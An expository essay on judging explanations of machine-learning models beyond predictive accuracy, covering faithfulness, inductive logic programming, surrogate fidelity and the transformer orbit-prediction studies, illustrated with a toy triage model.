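# Criteria for an explanation of a learned model beyond predictive accuracy

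## What an explanation of a learned model is an explanation of

A learned model is a function or a set of rules that a computer derives from data and uses to make predictions. A hospital might train one on past patients to decide which new patients to refer to a specialist, and a drug company might train one on tested molecules to predict which untested ones will work. People usually judge such a model by its predictive accuracy, the share of new cases it predicts correctly. But a model can be accurate even if nobody can give the reason for any single prediction, or tell whether what it learned would make sense to a doctor or a chemist. An explanation is a statement offered as that missing reason. The field that tries to produce such statements is called explainable AI, or XAI.

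The demand that a learner do more than predict is about as old as rule-based machine learning. In *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, Michalski (1983) proposed a comprehensibility postulate, which says that what a machine learns from examples should resemble the way people represent knowledge. Michalski thought the postulate crucial, but Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, observe that later researchers rarely did more about it than prefer small models. In 1988 Donald Michie proposed three criteria, which *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) takes up again. A learner meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong criterion if it also expresses what it learned in symbolic form, as rules or formulas that a person can read. It meets the ultra-strong criterion if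 people who learn those rules from it then perform better than people who studied the data alone, which only trials with people can establish. Most machine learning today aims at the weak criterion. A model can meet the strong criterion and still be implausible. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a model on which the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones, which anyone can read and apply but no meteorologist would accept.

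### A triage model

Suppose a model decides whether to refer a patient using three yes-or-no inputs: whether the patient has a positive test (T), a fever (F) and a cough (C). These inputs have eight possible combinations. The model refers the patient if T holds, or if F and C both hold. The correct rule is to refer the patient if and only if T holds.

| Test positive (T) | Fever (F) | Cough (C) | Model | Correct rule |
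|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | refer | refer |
| yes | yes | no | refer | refer |
| yes | no | yes | refer | refer |
| yes | no | no | refer | refer |
| no | yes | yes | **refer** | **do not refer** |
| no | yes | no | do not refer | do not refer |
| no | no | yes | do not refer | do not refer |
| no | no | no | do not refer | do not refer |

The model and the correct rule differ in one row, the patient with a fever, a cough and a negative test.

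### Why the model did it, and why the world is so

Someone who asks for an explanation of a model's referral may want to know why the model gave that output or why the patient needs a specialist. The second is a medical question, and its answer doesn't depend on the model.

"Because of the fever and the cough" correctly explains why the model referred the patient in the fifth row, but not why the patient needs a referral, since this patient doesn't need one. The opposite mistake, which is just as easy to make, is to take a sound medical rule for a description of the model. "The model refers people whose test is positive" is good medicine, but it isn't what the model does, and a doctor who believed it would not expect the model to refer this patient.

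An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model behaves or computes, so faithfulness is a requirement for answering the question about the model. For the question about the world, the main requirement is agreement with a domain theory, meaning background knowledge rich enough for people to derive conclusions about the domain from it. Agreement is not the only requirement, because a theory can be wrong too. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) calls the two kinds of question M-type (model) and W-type (world).

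Scientists who train a model to learn about nature want a W-type answer, about the world, but their tools mostly give M-type answers, about the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, explain why an M-type answer does not become a W-type one. A model h* approximates the real process f, and a method E computes an explanation g* = E(h*) from the model. Reliability compares the predictions of h* with the outcomes of f, while faithfulness compares g* with h*. Neither comparison involves the causes and mechanisms inside f, so even a perfect score on both cannot show that the model reaches its outputs in the way the world does. For example, a barometer may predict storms very well, but a complete account of its springs and levers does not explain what causes storms.

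Oh and Jin argue that showing that an explanation of a model also holds for the phenomenon requires support from outside the model, such as independent theory, evidence from systems whose structure is already known, or experiments on the phenomenon itself. They apply a version of this requirement even to claims offered only as hypotheses, which must fit prior theory, converge with evidence from known systems, or at least be testable. The last condition is easy to meet, so in practice, under their argument, scientists can use models to generate hypotheses but can't publish the results as findings.

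Other writers are more hopeful about using a model to learn about the world, though the two camps disagree less than they seem to. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) defends such inferences, citing the philosopher Emily Sullivan's view that a model can yield knowledge of the world as long as one can assess the "link uncertainty", or how well the model connects to the phenomenon. But it also concedes that without further assumptions these inferences reveal only associations. A hospital, for example, would learn that fever and referral go together in its records, but not whether fever is a reason to refer a patient.

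Much of the confusion comes from explanations that sound causal. For example, a rejected loan applicant may be told that a higher income would have changed the decision. This advice is useful only because the bank acts on the model's output, and it does not show that a higher income would make the applicant more likely to repay. Similarly, the triage model would not have referred the patient in the fifth row without the fever. A tablet that lowers the patient's temperature will therefore change the model's output, but it will not affect the illness.

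*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) likens the habit of presenting patterns inside a model as explanations of the world to pseudo-science. It also fairly asks why explanations that concern only the model should make a doctor trust it. Perhaps they shouldn't, but they can be useful whether or not they increase trust. A doctor who learns that fever with cough triggers a referral can check this against medical knowledge and find the error. That check requires an accurate account of what the model does, so the question about the model comes first.

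### Trains, rules and entailment

To check an explanation by logic, one has to write it as logical statements. Inductive logic programming (ILP) is machine learning in which the examples, background knowledge and hypotheses are all logic programs, which are sets of facts and if-then rules. In its best-known puzzle, which comes from Michalski, the task is to find a rule that separates eastbound trains from westbound ones. The trains' cars differ in length, shape, load and whether they are open or closed.

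Here are some facts about one train, t1, which has two cars:

```
has_car(t1, c1).   short(c1).   closed(c1).
has_car(t1, c2).   long(c2).    open(c2).
```

These facts are background knowledge, written B: what the learner has in advance. B can also contain general rules about the domain. The hypothesis, written H, is what the learner adds:

```
eastbound(X) :- has_car(X, Y), short(Y), closed(Y).
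```

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and", so the rule means that a train X is eastbound if it has a car Y that is short and closed. The example, written e, is `eastbound(t1)`. Substituting t1 for X and c1 for Y turns all three conditions into facts in B, so `eastbound(t1)` follows. This is written B ∪ H ⊨ e, meaning that B and H together entail e, so e must be true whenever everything in B and H is true. Both are needed because B contains nothing about directions and H contains no particular train.

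*Logical Explanations for Deep Relational Machines Using Relevance Information* (Srinivasan, Vig and Bain, 2018) uses this definition of an explanation: given B, a set of rules H explains e when B ∪ H ⊨ e. The paper pairs a neural network that makes predictions with a set of logical rules that explains them. The definition can apply to either of the two questions, depending on what e records. If e is the direction in which the train really travels, H purports to explain a fact. If e is the label that the network gave the train, H purports to explain a prediction. The formula is the same in both cases and does not refer to the network's workings.

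When the learned model is itself a set of rules, it is easy to explain, because the rule that applied to a case is also how the model reached its output. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, describe an early case from drug design, in which an ILP system called Golem received pairs of variants of the antibiotic trimethoprim, the first more active than the second, along with facts about their chemical structure. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, recalls the case as an illustration of how chemical background knowledge can constrain hypotheses. One of the rules Golem learned ranks drug A above drug B if B has nothing attached at positions 4 and 5 and a very flexible group at position 3, while A's group at position 3 is less flexible, has a polarisability of 1 and donates no hydrogen. A chemist can see from this rule exactly why the model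 ranks A higher, but not whether flexibility at position 3 has anything to do with how the drug works.

### How little entailment asks

Srinivasan and colleagues hold that entailment is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. They note that the statistician I. J. Good thought it was neither. Good had a point about necessity, since smoking can help explain a case of lung cancer without guaranteeing it. They agree with Good that entailment is not sufficient, and a simple construction shows why.

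A rule can have as its conditions every feature of t1 that B can express, such as having a short car, a closed car and a long car, and "eastbound" as its conclusion. Since t1 meets every condition, the rule and B entail `eastbound(t1)`, so a complete description of the train passes as an explanation of its direction. The same method works for any example and any label, so if t1 had been westbound, the same list of features would have "explained" that.

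Removing conditions also preserves the entailment. If k features are true of t1, each of their 2ᵏ subsets makes a rule that entails the right label, including the rule with no conditions, which says that every train is eastbound. Ten features yield 1,024 explanations of a single label. Some differences between these explanations are easy to miss. Srinivasan and colleagues rewrite "has a car that is short and closed" as two features, "has a short car" and "has a closed car". The two versions are not equivalent, because a train with a short open car and a long closed one satisfies only the second, but both entail the right label for t1.

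An ILP learner normally faces a harder test than this because it has to handle many examples at once. In the standard setting that Cropper and Dumančić define, a hypothesis together with B must entail every positive example (completeness) and no negative example (consistency). Consistency excludes the rule with no conditions but still allows memorisation. A hypothesis made up of one full description per eastbound train is complete and consistent, as long as no westbound train has all the features of an eastbound one.

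Researchers add a preference for shorter rules. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) ranks hypotheses first by the number of training examples they misclassify and then by the number of literals, the elementary statements that make up a rule. *SLR* (2025) gives language models train puzzles in which they must find the shortest rule that separates two groups of trains. Entailment doesn't favour shorter rules, so brevity is an extra criterion that needs its own defence. It also doesn't always leave a single explanation. In *V-LoL* (2023), a set of train puzzles in pictures, one rule says that a train is eastbound if it has a short closed car, or if it carries a golden vase with a barrel somewhere behind it. A train that meets both conditions has two reasonable explanations.

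The triage model has the same structure. The patient in the first row has a positive test (T), a fever (F) and a cough (C). These three features have eight subsets, each of which gives a rule that entails the referral. Three of the rules, "refer if F", "refer if C" and "refer everyone", misdescribe the model, which sends home a patient who has only a fever or only a cough. Another three, "refer if T and F", "refer if T and C" and "refer if T, F and C", never contradict the model but include unnecessary conditions. The remaining two, "refer if T" and "refer if F and C", describe the model correctly, but only "refer if T" is also medically correct.

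### The order of the checks

Someone judging an explanation would first check the model's predictive accuracy, because explaining a model that nobody should use is seldom worth much effort. They would then check whether the explanation is faithful to the model. One measure of faithfulness is fidelity, the share of cases on which the explanation and the model give the same output. For some models, one can also prove that the conditions stated in the explanation guarantee the prediction. The first three triage rules fail on faithfulness, and simplicity then rules out the three with idle conditions.

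The next step is to check the explanation against knowledge of the domain. The weaker check is whether a rule contradicts anything experts already know, and the stronger one is whether they can derive it from a theory of the domain. "Refer if F and C" fails here. Even "refer if T" needs a further check that its symbols mean what they appear to mean, since a column headed "test positive" might record only that somebody ordered a test. Trials with people come last, because a full trial is expensive and one that uses a false rule measures how well people learn a mistake. Fürnkranz and colleagues would put some of this work with people earlier, since a person has to understand a rule before comparing it with what they know. If several explanations pass every check, or if the criteria conflict, someone still has to choose.

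## What predictive accuracy shows and what it leaves open

High predictive accuracy does not show that a model is explainable. Accuracy depends only on a model's outputs, so two models that give the same output on every case get the same score, even if people can understand how one works but not the other.

The score also measures accuracy only on cases like those in the test. Suppose 2% of a hospital's patients have a fever, a cough and a negative test. The triage model wrongly refers these patients and gets everyone else right, so its accuracy is 98%. If an evaluator tries it on 100 random patients, there is a 13% chance that the sample includes none of these patients. The model then scores 100%, as the correct rule would. More testing would catch this error, but some gaps in coverage would remain however long the testing went on.

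### Thousands of trees for twenty examples

A decision tree classifies a case by a series of questions, each answer leading to another question or to a verdict. Learning programs usually return a single tree, even when others fit the data equally well. In 1994 Murphy and Pazzani, in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, used a massively parallel computer to build all the trees that fit the data in a small problem. Each case had five yes-or-no features (A, B, X, Y and Z), giving 32 possible cases, and the correct verdict was yes whenever X, Y and Z all held or A and B both held. In each of 100 trials they picked 20 cases at random, built every tree that classified all 20 correctly, and tested those trees on the other 12. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, put the number of trees at over 25,000.

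Each of the 12 unseen cases can be yes or no, so 2¹² = 4,096 different functions agree with the 20 examples, and many trees can compute the same function.

Over all sizes, an average of about 400 trees were correct, which is between 1% and 2% of the total. No tree with fewer than eight questions can express the concept. Of the trees with exactly eight, an average of 377 fitted the 20 examples, and only about 18 of those were also right on the other 12. A test on new cases therefore rules out nearly all of the trees, and a tree picked at random without that test would almost certainly be wrong.

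Murphy and Pazzani found 72 different eight-question decision trees that correctly classify all 32 possible cases, so further testing can't separate them. The questions that lead to a verdict can therefore differ depending on which tree the program happens to return.

Philosophers of science say that data underdetermine a theory when rival theories fit the data equally well. Machine-learning researchers call the existence of many models with similar scores the Rashomon effect. It also occurs in practical applications. Pazzani and colleagues learned rules for dementia screening that were about equally accurate whether or not they contradicted medical expectations.

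### Chess trees that a chess master could not read

A decision tree can be accurate without explaining itself, even though it is symbolic, as chess programs of the early 1980s showed. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, describes ID3, a program by Ross Quinlan that learns decision trees from examples. In one task, from the endgame of king and rook against king and knight, the tree had to decide whether the rook's side had a move that would let it capture the knight or give checkmate whatever the reply. Chess masters could take half a minute over such a position and occasionally got it wrong.

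Quinlan worked out 49 attributes for describing a chess position, and ID3 used 715 examples to build a tree with 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The tree was as accurate as the best search program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months, and it ran five times faster. But a chess master found the tree "completely opaque", and Michie adds that not even isolated parts of it made sense. The difficulty was probably in how the tree combined the attributes rather than in the attributes themselves, since a person had devised every one.

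*The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (Shapiro, 1983) gives good reason to doubt that the opaque trees would have made sense if they had been fully correct. Shapiro studied the chess ending in which White, to move, has a king and a pawn one step from promotion, and Black has a king and a rook. From only 175 examples, ID3 built a tree that was correct on all 209,718 legal positions, so there were no new cases on which it could fail.

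Shapiro wanted a rule that was also "brain-compatible", meaning that a person can understand it and check it in their head against any case. Ordinary induction had tended to produce rules that users found opaque. Shapiro therefore divided the ending into a hierarchy of nine smaller problems and used ID3 to learn a small tree for each from a chess expert's examples. The combined rule was again correct on every position, and Shapiro reports that people could understand it. The two rules give the same 209,718 outputs, so accuracy can't account for the difference between them.

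Shapiro argues that professionals who cannot follow a system will refuse to use it, even if they know it outperforms them, or will use it but override it at the wrong moment. The thesis cites a steel mill at Hoogovens where output fell in 1975 after the company installed automatic controls. The operators did not understand the controls and stepped in late, only after something had clearly gone wrong, and the mill did worse than plants using traditional methods.

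### A network that predicts orbits

People can't read a large neural network the way they read a decision tree, so they are tempted to treat accurate prediction as a sign that the network has found the laws behind its data. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has also learned Newton's law of gravitation. Johannes Kepler could predict the orbits by describing them as ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a force that also explains much else, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

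Researchers trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict each position of simulated planets from the earlier ones, using data from ten million solar systems. On solar systems it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect prediction. Its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

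To find out what lay behind these predictions, Vafa and colleagues looked at how the network fills gaps. Any learner that sees only a few examples has to guess the rest. By a result known as the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner guesses better than any other on average over all possible functions. Each learner does well on some functions and badly on others, and the functions it tends towards are its inductive bias. A network that had absorbed Newtonian mechanics should fill gaps in a new physics task in a Newtonian way. Their test, the inductive bias probe, goes as follows:

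1. Choose the state, meaning the quantities that fix what happens next according to the theory. In Newtonian mechanics these are the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. Every example pairs an orbit with a number that a simple linear formula computes from the state, and the formula differs from dataset to dataset.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means training it a little further. This gives 100 networks.
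4. Run all 100 on the same new orbits.
5. For each pair of new orbits, measure how close the predictions are. Networks that work from the state should treat two orbits alike if their states are alike, and differently if they are not.
6. Do the same with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state, and compare the two patterns.

The probe checks which orbits the networks treat as similar. It does not score individual answers as right or wrong, because more than one way of extrapolating from 100 examples can be consistent with the theory. The transformer's pattern was far from the oracle's. It often gave similar predictions for orbits with very different states, and different predictions for orbits with nearly the same states.

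They also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force itself. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor when it was fine-tuned on 1% of the true forces. They also applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the transformer's force predictions in five samples from a larger collection of solar systems. The search returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five leave out distance. The same search found Newton's law all five times when the predictions came from an oracle.

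The comparison somewhat favors the oracle, which receives the masses, while the transformer receives only positions, and an orbit reveals almost nothing about the planet's own mass. Vafa and colleagues eased this problem by including two true force values from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied within an orbit. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search still returned a wrong formula. The five formulas are probably just fits to bad predictions, since a formula search returns something whatever numbers it receives, so they don't show that the network stores five strange laws. The safer conclusion is that nearly perfect orbit prediction did not give the network a usable notion of force.

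Results from the board game Othello hint at what such networks learn instead. Networks trained on game records chose legal moves more than 99% of the time. Yet when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. Its training had required only a plausible next move, and a rough representation of the board was enough to produce one.

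### From Kepler to Newton

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton*, tracing the failure to the design of the network. One fault was that the original design split each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated the bins as unrelated symbols, so the network had to learn which positions were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Using plain numbers for the coordinates and adding noise to them during training solved that problem but did not produce a Newtonian network.

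Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position follows from its current position and the one before, so Liu and colleagues cut the network's context length, the number of past positions available to it, to two. They then used linear probes, which test how well a weighted sum of the network's internal activations reproduces some quantity. An R² close to 1 means the quantity is easy to read off from the activations.

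| Context length | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 positions | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

The network represents the force almost exactly when its context is short, and the ellipse when its context is long. So transformers can learn something Newtonian from orbits, which the earlier result had put in doubt. But the inference from accuracy to mechanism now looks even weaker, because the last column shows that the long-context network predicts better. An ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise, so an evaluator who chose by accuracy would choose the Keplerian network over the Newtonian one.

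Neither simulation included the pull of planets on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. Kepler's description is correct on such data, and a test score gives no reason to prefer Newton's. The preference came from the researchers, who already knew that two positions are enough. Locality in time is a fairly general assumption in physics, but someone looking for an unknown law would not know how short to make the context.

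The evidence for the Newtonian network has limits too. A linear probe can show that a quantity is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks. They also kept the sun's pull the same in every orbit, so the masses in Newton's formula never varied. They conclude that prediction is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of how the world works.

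### The case for accuracy

An explanation that predicts badly explains little, so predictive accuracy is necessary even though it is not sufficient. *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (Santi, Dal Palù and colleagues, 2026) provides an example. Forecasters in the Italian region of Friuli Venezia Giulia publish a daily map with symbols for sky and rain at nine locations. An inductive logic programming (ILP) system called FastLAS2 learned rules that connect these symbols to facts about cloud, humidity, temperature and wind. In each of five rounds, the system learned from 56 of the 70 days of data and was validated on the other 14.

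The rules are easy to read. One predicts light rain for Gorizia in winter if there are fewer than three hours of cloud and the humidity falls there in the afternoon while rising in nearby Trieste. The rules were about 85% accurate on the training days but 57% accurate on the validation days. Recall, the share of actual instances that the rules identify, fell from about 0.84 to 0.32.

Santi and colleagues say that their main aim was explainability, but their claim that the rules "already demonstrate strong explanatory capabilities" is hard to accept. The same observatory issued the bulletins on the validation days, so rules that captured its forecasters' reasoning should have worked on those days too. An accuracy of 57% may well beat guessing, since there are several symbols to choose from, but it is too low to support the claim that the forecasters chose a symbol for the reasons in the rule.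 The small dataset and the detail lost in turning weather maps into logical facts probably account for much of the failure, which is a reason to expect better rules later.

Measuring accuracy can also show experts that they are wrong. Michie describes a 1970s project in which a plant pathologist wrote rules for diagnosing soybean diseases and a program learned its own rules from 307 cases. On 376 new cases, the pathologist's rules were 83% accurate, while the learned rules made one mistake. The pathologist improved the handwritten rules until they reached 93%, then gave up and adopted the learned ones as a reference. Reading the two sets side by side would probably not have shown which was better, because the pathologist had believed the first set. But the pathologist could read the learned rules, and would have had little use for correct diagnoses without rules.

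A more radical view is that accurate predictions in tests are all the justification a model needs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and patients were right to take it. Michie grants that a black box is tolerable in some applications, and Pazzani and colleagues say they would tolerate rules that violate expectations if accuracy required them. This view seems right if the only question is whether to rely on a model's outputs in conditions like those of the test. It is much weaker where the worst situations are too rare to appear in any test, and Michie does not accept black boxes in systems such as the control software of nuclear power stations. The view also doesn't help a doctor who wants to know what to change after the triage model has made a mistake.

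A model that gets thousands of new cases right must have captured some real regularity, since it could hardly do so by luck, but that regularity may be very different from the one the evaluator has in mind. The long-context network captured the shape of an ellipse, and the Othello networks captured which moves were legal. It would have been wrong to infer from their scores that the long-context network had learned gravity or that the Othello networks had learned the state of the board.

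### Reading a high score

If a model makes no mistakes on n randomly chosen new cases, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases is below about 3/n. For 300 cases, that bound is about 1%. It holds for any model, including one that nobody understands.

The evaluator needs to know where the test cases came from. Murphy and Pazzani measured error both on the 12 cases absent from training and on cases drawn from all 32. The second method gave much lower error rates because it included cases the trees had already fitted. A tree that gets all 20 training cases and half of the 12 unseen cases right scores 50% by the first method and 26 out of 32, or 81%, by the second.

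An overall score is also a poor measure of accuracy for any particular group of patients. The triage model is 98% accurate overall but wrong about every patient with a fever, a cough and a negative test. An evaluator who knows which groups matter can find this error by scoring each one separately, but otherwise has to look at the rule.

A score on shifted data, meaning data from a different place or period than the training data, is better evidence than another score on the same kind of data, but only for ruling out wrong models that would do worse on the shifted data. Suppose a flu outbreak raises the share of patients with a fever, a cough and a negative test from 2% to 30%. The triage model misclassifies these patients, so its accuracy drops to 70%, while the correct rule stays at 100%. If the shift instead brings in more patients with positive tests, the triage model's score goes up,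 and an evaluator may mistake this for robustness. Before giving a model credit for a good score on shifted data, an evaluator should therefore ask which wrong models would have failed on that data.

A system in which heavy planets visibly pull one another off their ellipses would help to tell Kepler's account of the orbits from Newton's, but more solar systems like those already tested would not. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a force-based network would cope with cases far outside its training data. No change in the test positions can separate Shapiro's two chess rules, because they agree on every legal position.

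A bad score on shifted data is evidence against the model, but not necessarily against an explanation of it. A faithful description of the triage model stays faithful during the flu outbreak, even though the model is wrong about almost a third of the patients then.

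## Measuring whether an explanation is faithful to the model

Fidelity, the usual measure of faithfulness, applies only to explanations that give outputs of their own. Such an explanation usually takes the form of a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that someone fits to the outputs of the original. Write f for the model, g for the surrogate and h for the correct answer. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defines two scores over a set of test cases x:

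fidelity = 1 − Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)]

accuracy = 1 − Pr[g(x) ≠ h(x)]

The rule "refer if and only if T" can serve as a surrogate for the triage model. It is the correct rule, so its accuracy on the patients is 100%. But it disagrees with the model in one of the eight rows, so its fidelity to the model is 7/8, or 87.5%.

When an evaluator cares only about one patient and similar cases, local fidelity measures how often the surrogate agrees with the model on inputs near that patient's. For yes-or-no features, a simple distance is the Hamming distance, the number of features on which two cases differ. For a patient with none of the three features, the cases within a distance of one are that patient and three others, and the surrogate agrees with the model on all four. For the patient with a fever, a cough and a negative test, it agrees on the three neighbours but not on the patient whose referral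 it was meant to explain. An evaluator who scored only the neighbours would therefore report perfect local fidelity.

### Rules extracted from neural networks

Researchers in the 1990s used fidelity to judge rules they had extracted from trained neural networks. Zhou summarises the four criteria that Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed for such rules in 1995: fidelity, accuracy, consistency and comprehensibility. They called rules consistent if the rules extracted after separate training runs classify test cases alike, and they measured comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each.

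*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, by Craven and Shavlik, describes TREPAN, a program that builds a decision tree to imitate a network. An ordinary tree learner runs short of examples as the tree branches, but TREPAN can make up new cases and run the network to label them. It considers at least 1,000 cases before choosing each question, works first on the branch where it can most improve fidelity, and stops at 15 questions. The paper compares TREPAN's trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns directly from the data.

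| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters (DNA that starts a gene) | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The tree's fidelity on the promoter task is 85.7%, but it reproduces only about 40% of the network's mistakes, so someone who read it to find out where the network goes wrong would miss most of the errors. The task has two possible answers, so whenever the tree and the network disagree, exactly one of them is right. They disagree on 14.3% of the sequences, and the network's accuracy is 3 points higher, so the network alone is right on about 8.7% of the sequences and the tree alone on about 5.7%. The network is wrong on 9.4% in total, which leaves about 3.7% where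 both are wrong, or about 40% of the network's mistakes.

Zhou describes a dilemma between fidelity and accuracy. When the network gets a case wrong, revising the rules to match it makes them less accurate, while revising them to give the right answer makes them less faithful. Rules with 100% fidelity are exactly as accurate as the network, even if an earlier version of the rules was more accurate. Zhou's solution is to choose between the two based on what the rules are for. People who use the network only to get an accurate, readable model should ignore fidelity. People who want to understand the network should ignore the rules' accuracy, and should be unhappy with rules that are more accurate than the network, because such rules can't be reproducing all of its mistakes.

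### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that surrogate explanations "must be wrong". A perfectly faithful surrogate would equal the model and make it unnecessary. Any other surrogate is wrong for some inputs. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, its explanations of the other 10% are wrong, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

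Rudin's "must" is too strong, since a readable surrogate can have perfect fidelity. Shapiro's readable chess rule gave the same output as the opaque tree on every legal position. Rudin could answer that one should then discard the tree and use the rule, which is in effect the paper's main recommendation. One of its examples is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to estimate whether a person will reoffend. It requires more than 130 inputs, but a model with three rules about age and the number of past crimes predicts equally well. Where such a model exists, there seems to be little reason to explain an unreadable one instead.

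The point about the untrustworthy tenth is also weaker than it looks, because a user can run the surrogate and the model on the case in question and set the explanation aside if they disagree. But this check can't detect a surrogate that gives the same output for a different reason. In Rudin's example, most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that used race could match such a model fairly well even though the model didn't use race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin would call such surrogates summaries of predictions instead of explanations.

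Others reply that an explanation doesn't have to be exactly true. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, points out that scientists commonly use idealisations, which are deliberate distortions, and have not historically demanded strict fidelity to the truth. *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* compares simple surrogates to the toy models used in science, with the difference that a surrogate represents another model rather than the world. The comparison only partly helps, because the user of a surrogate seldom knows what it leaves out, whereas a physicist who ignores air resistance knows that this matters more for a feather than for a cannonball. But the surrogate's user is in a better position to find out, because they can run the original model on as many new cases as they like.

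Perfect fidelity is hard to get. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) cites proofs that, for most non-trivial models, producing an explanation that is both readable and exactly faithful is computationally intractable, meaning roughly that the work becomes unmanageable as the models grow. For a large model, the useful question is usually where the surrogate and the model disagree, and whether anyone's decision depends on those cases.

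### Choosing the inputs

Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate agrees with the model, so it depends on which cases the evaluator uses. During the flu outbreak, the fidelity of "refer if and only if T" drops from 98% to 70%, although neither the surrogate nor the model has changed. In *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022) conclude that evaluators may need to measure faithfulness again in each new setting. An explanation of an animal recogniser can reasonably ignore marsupials in North America, but not in Australia.

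They also show how to score an explanation that is only a condition, such as "because of the fever". Its precision is the chance that another case which meets the condition gets the same output:

precision at x = Pr[f(x′) = f(x), given that x′ meets the condition]

For the patient with a fever, a cough and a negative test, "fever" has a precision of 3/4 over the rows of the table, because the model sends home a patient who has only a fever. "Fever and cough" has a precision of 1. If precision were measured on a ward where every patient with a fever also coughs, "fever" would score 1 too, and the evaluator would not notice that the explanation is incomplete. Guaranteeing a precision of 1 on every possible input, rather than on a sample, requires a proof.

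Local measures also require deciding which cases count as near the original. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes several mistakes in choosing these cases. An evaluator who changes one feature at a time can miss features that work together. In the triage model, for instance, changing any single feature of the patient who has all three doesn't change the referral, so none of them seems to matter. Artificial edits can produce impossible cases, such as breast cancer patients with contradictory records. And if the new case is too far from the original, the test measures something other than faithfulness. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. That explanation doesn't help predict whether the model will also answer that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, unless one knows what weight it has learned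 for the bill.

An explanation that fits the model better locally can still be less faithful to it. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, tested LIME, a program that explains a prediction by fitting a simple model, typically a linear one, to the original model's outputs on nearby inputs. They applied it to a decision tree to compare its explanation with the tree's actual rules. The tree predicts which of 12 medieval copyists wrote a passage of the Avila Bible from ten measurements of the writing. With the original measurements, LIME gave the top ranks to the ones the tree used and correctly showed which counted for and against the prediction, but its fit was poor, with an R² of 0.13. When Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez overwrote three random measurements with a meaningless value, R² rose to 0.39, but LIME got the direction of some of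 the evidence wrong. Choosing between the two explanations by R² would therefore have favored the worse one, although this was a single prediction by a single tree, and 0.39 isn't a good fit either.

### Removing features

Many explanations give no outputs that an evaluator could compare with the model's. An attribution assigns each feature a number for its importance, and a rationale picks out a few features as the reasons. Evaluators test these by changing or removing features and recording what happens to the model's score s(x), such as the probability it assigns to its answer. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three such measures:

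- **Infidelity** = E[(φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]. Here φ is the list of attributions, I is a random change to the input, and E is the average over such changes. The attributions should predict how far the score falls, so lower is better.
- **Sufficiency** = s(x) − s(x with only the rationale R). If the rationale is enough for the answer, the score hardly falls, so lower is better.
- **Comprehensiveness** = s(x) − s(x without R). If the answer depends on the rationale, the score falls a lot, so higher is better.

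Let s be 1 if the triage model refers a patient and 0 if it doesn't, and let removing a feature mean changing it from "yes" to "no". Suppose the rationale for referring the patient with all three features is "positive test". With only the positive test left, the model still refers the patient, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible. Without the positive test, the model still refers the patient because of the fever and cough, so comprehensiveness is also 0, the worst possible for this model. Both scores are correct, because the positive test was enough for the referral but wasn't necessary for it.

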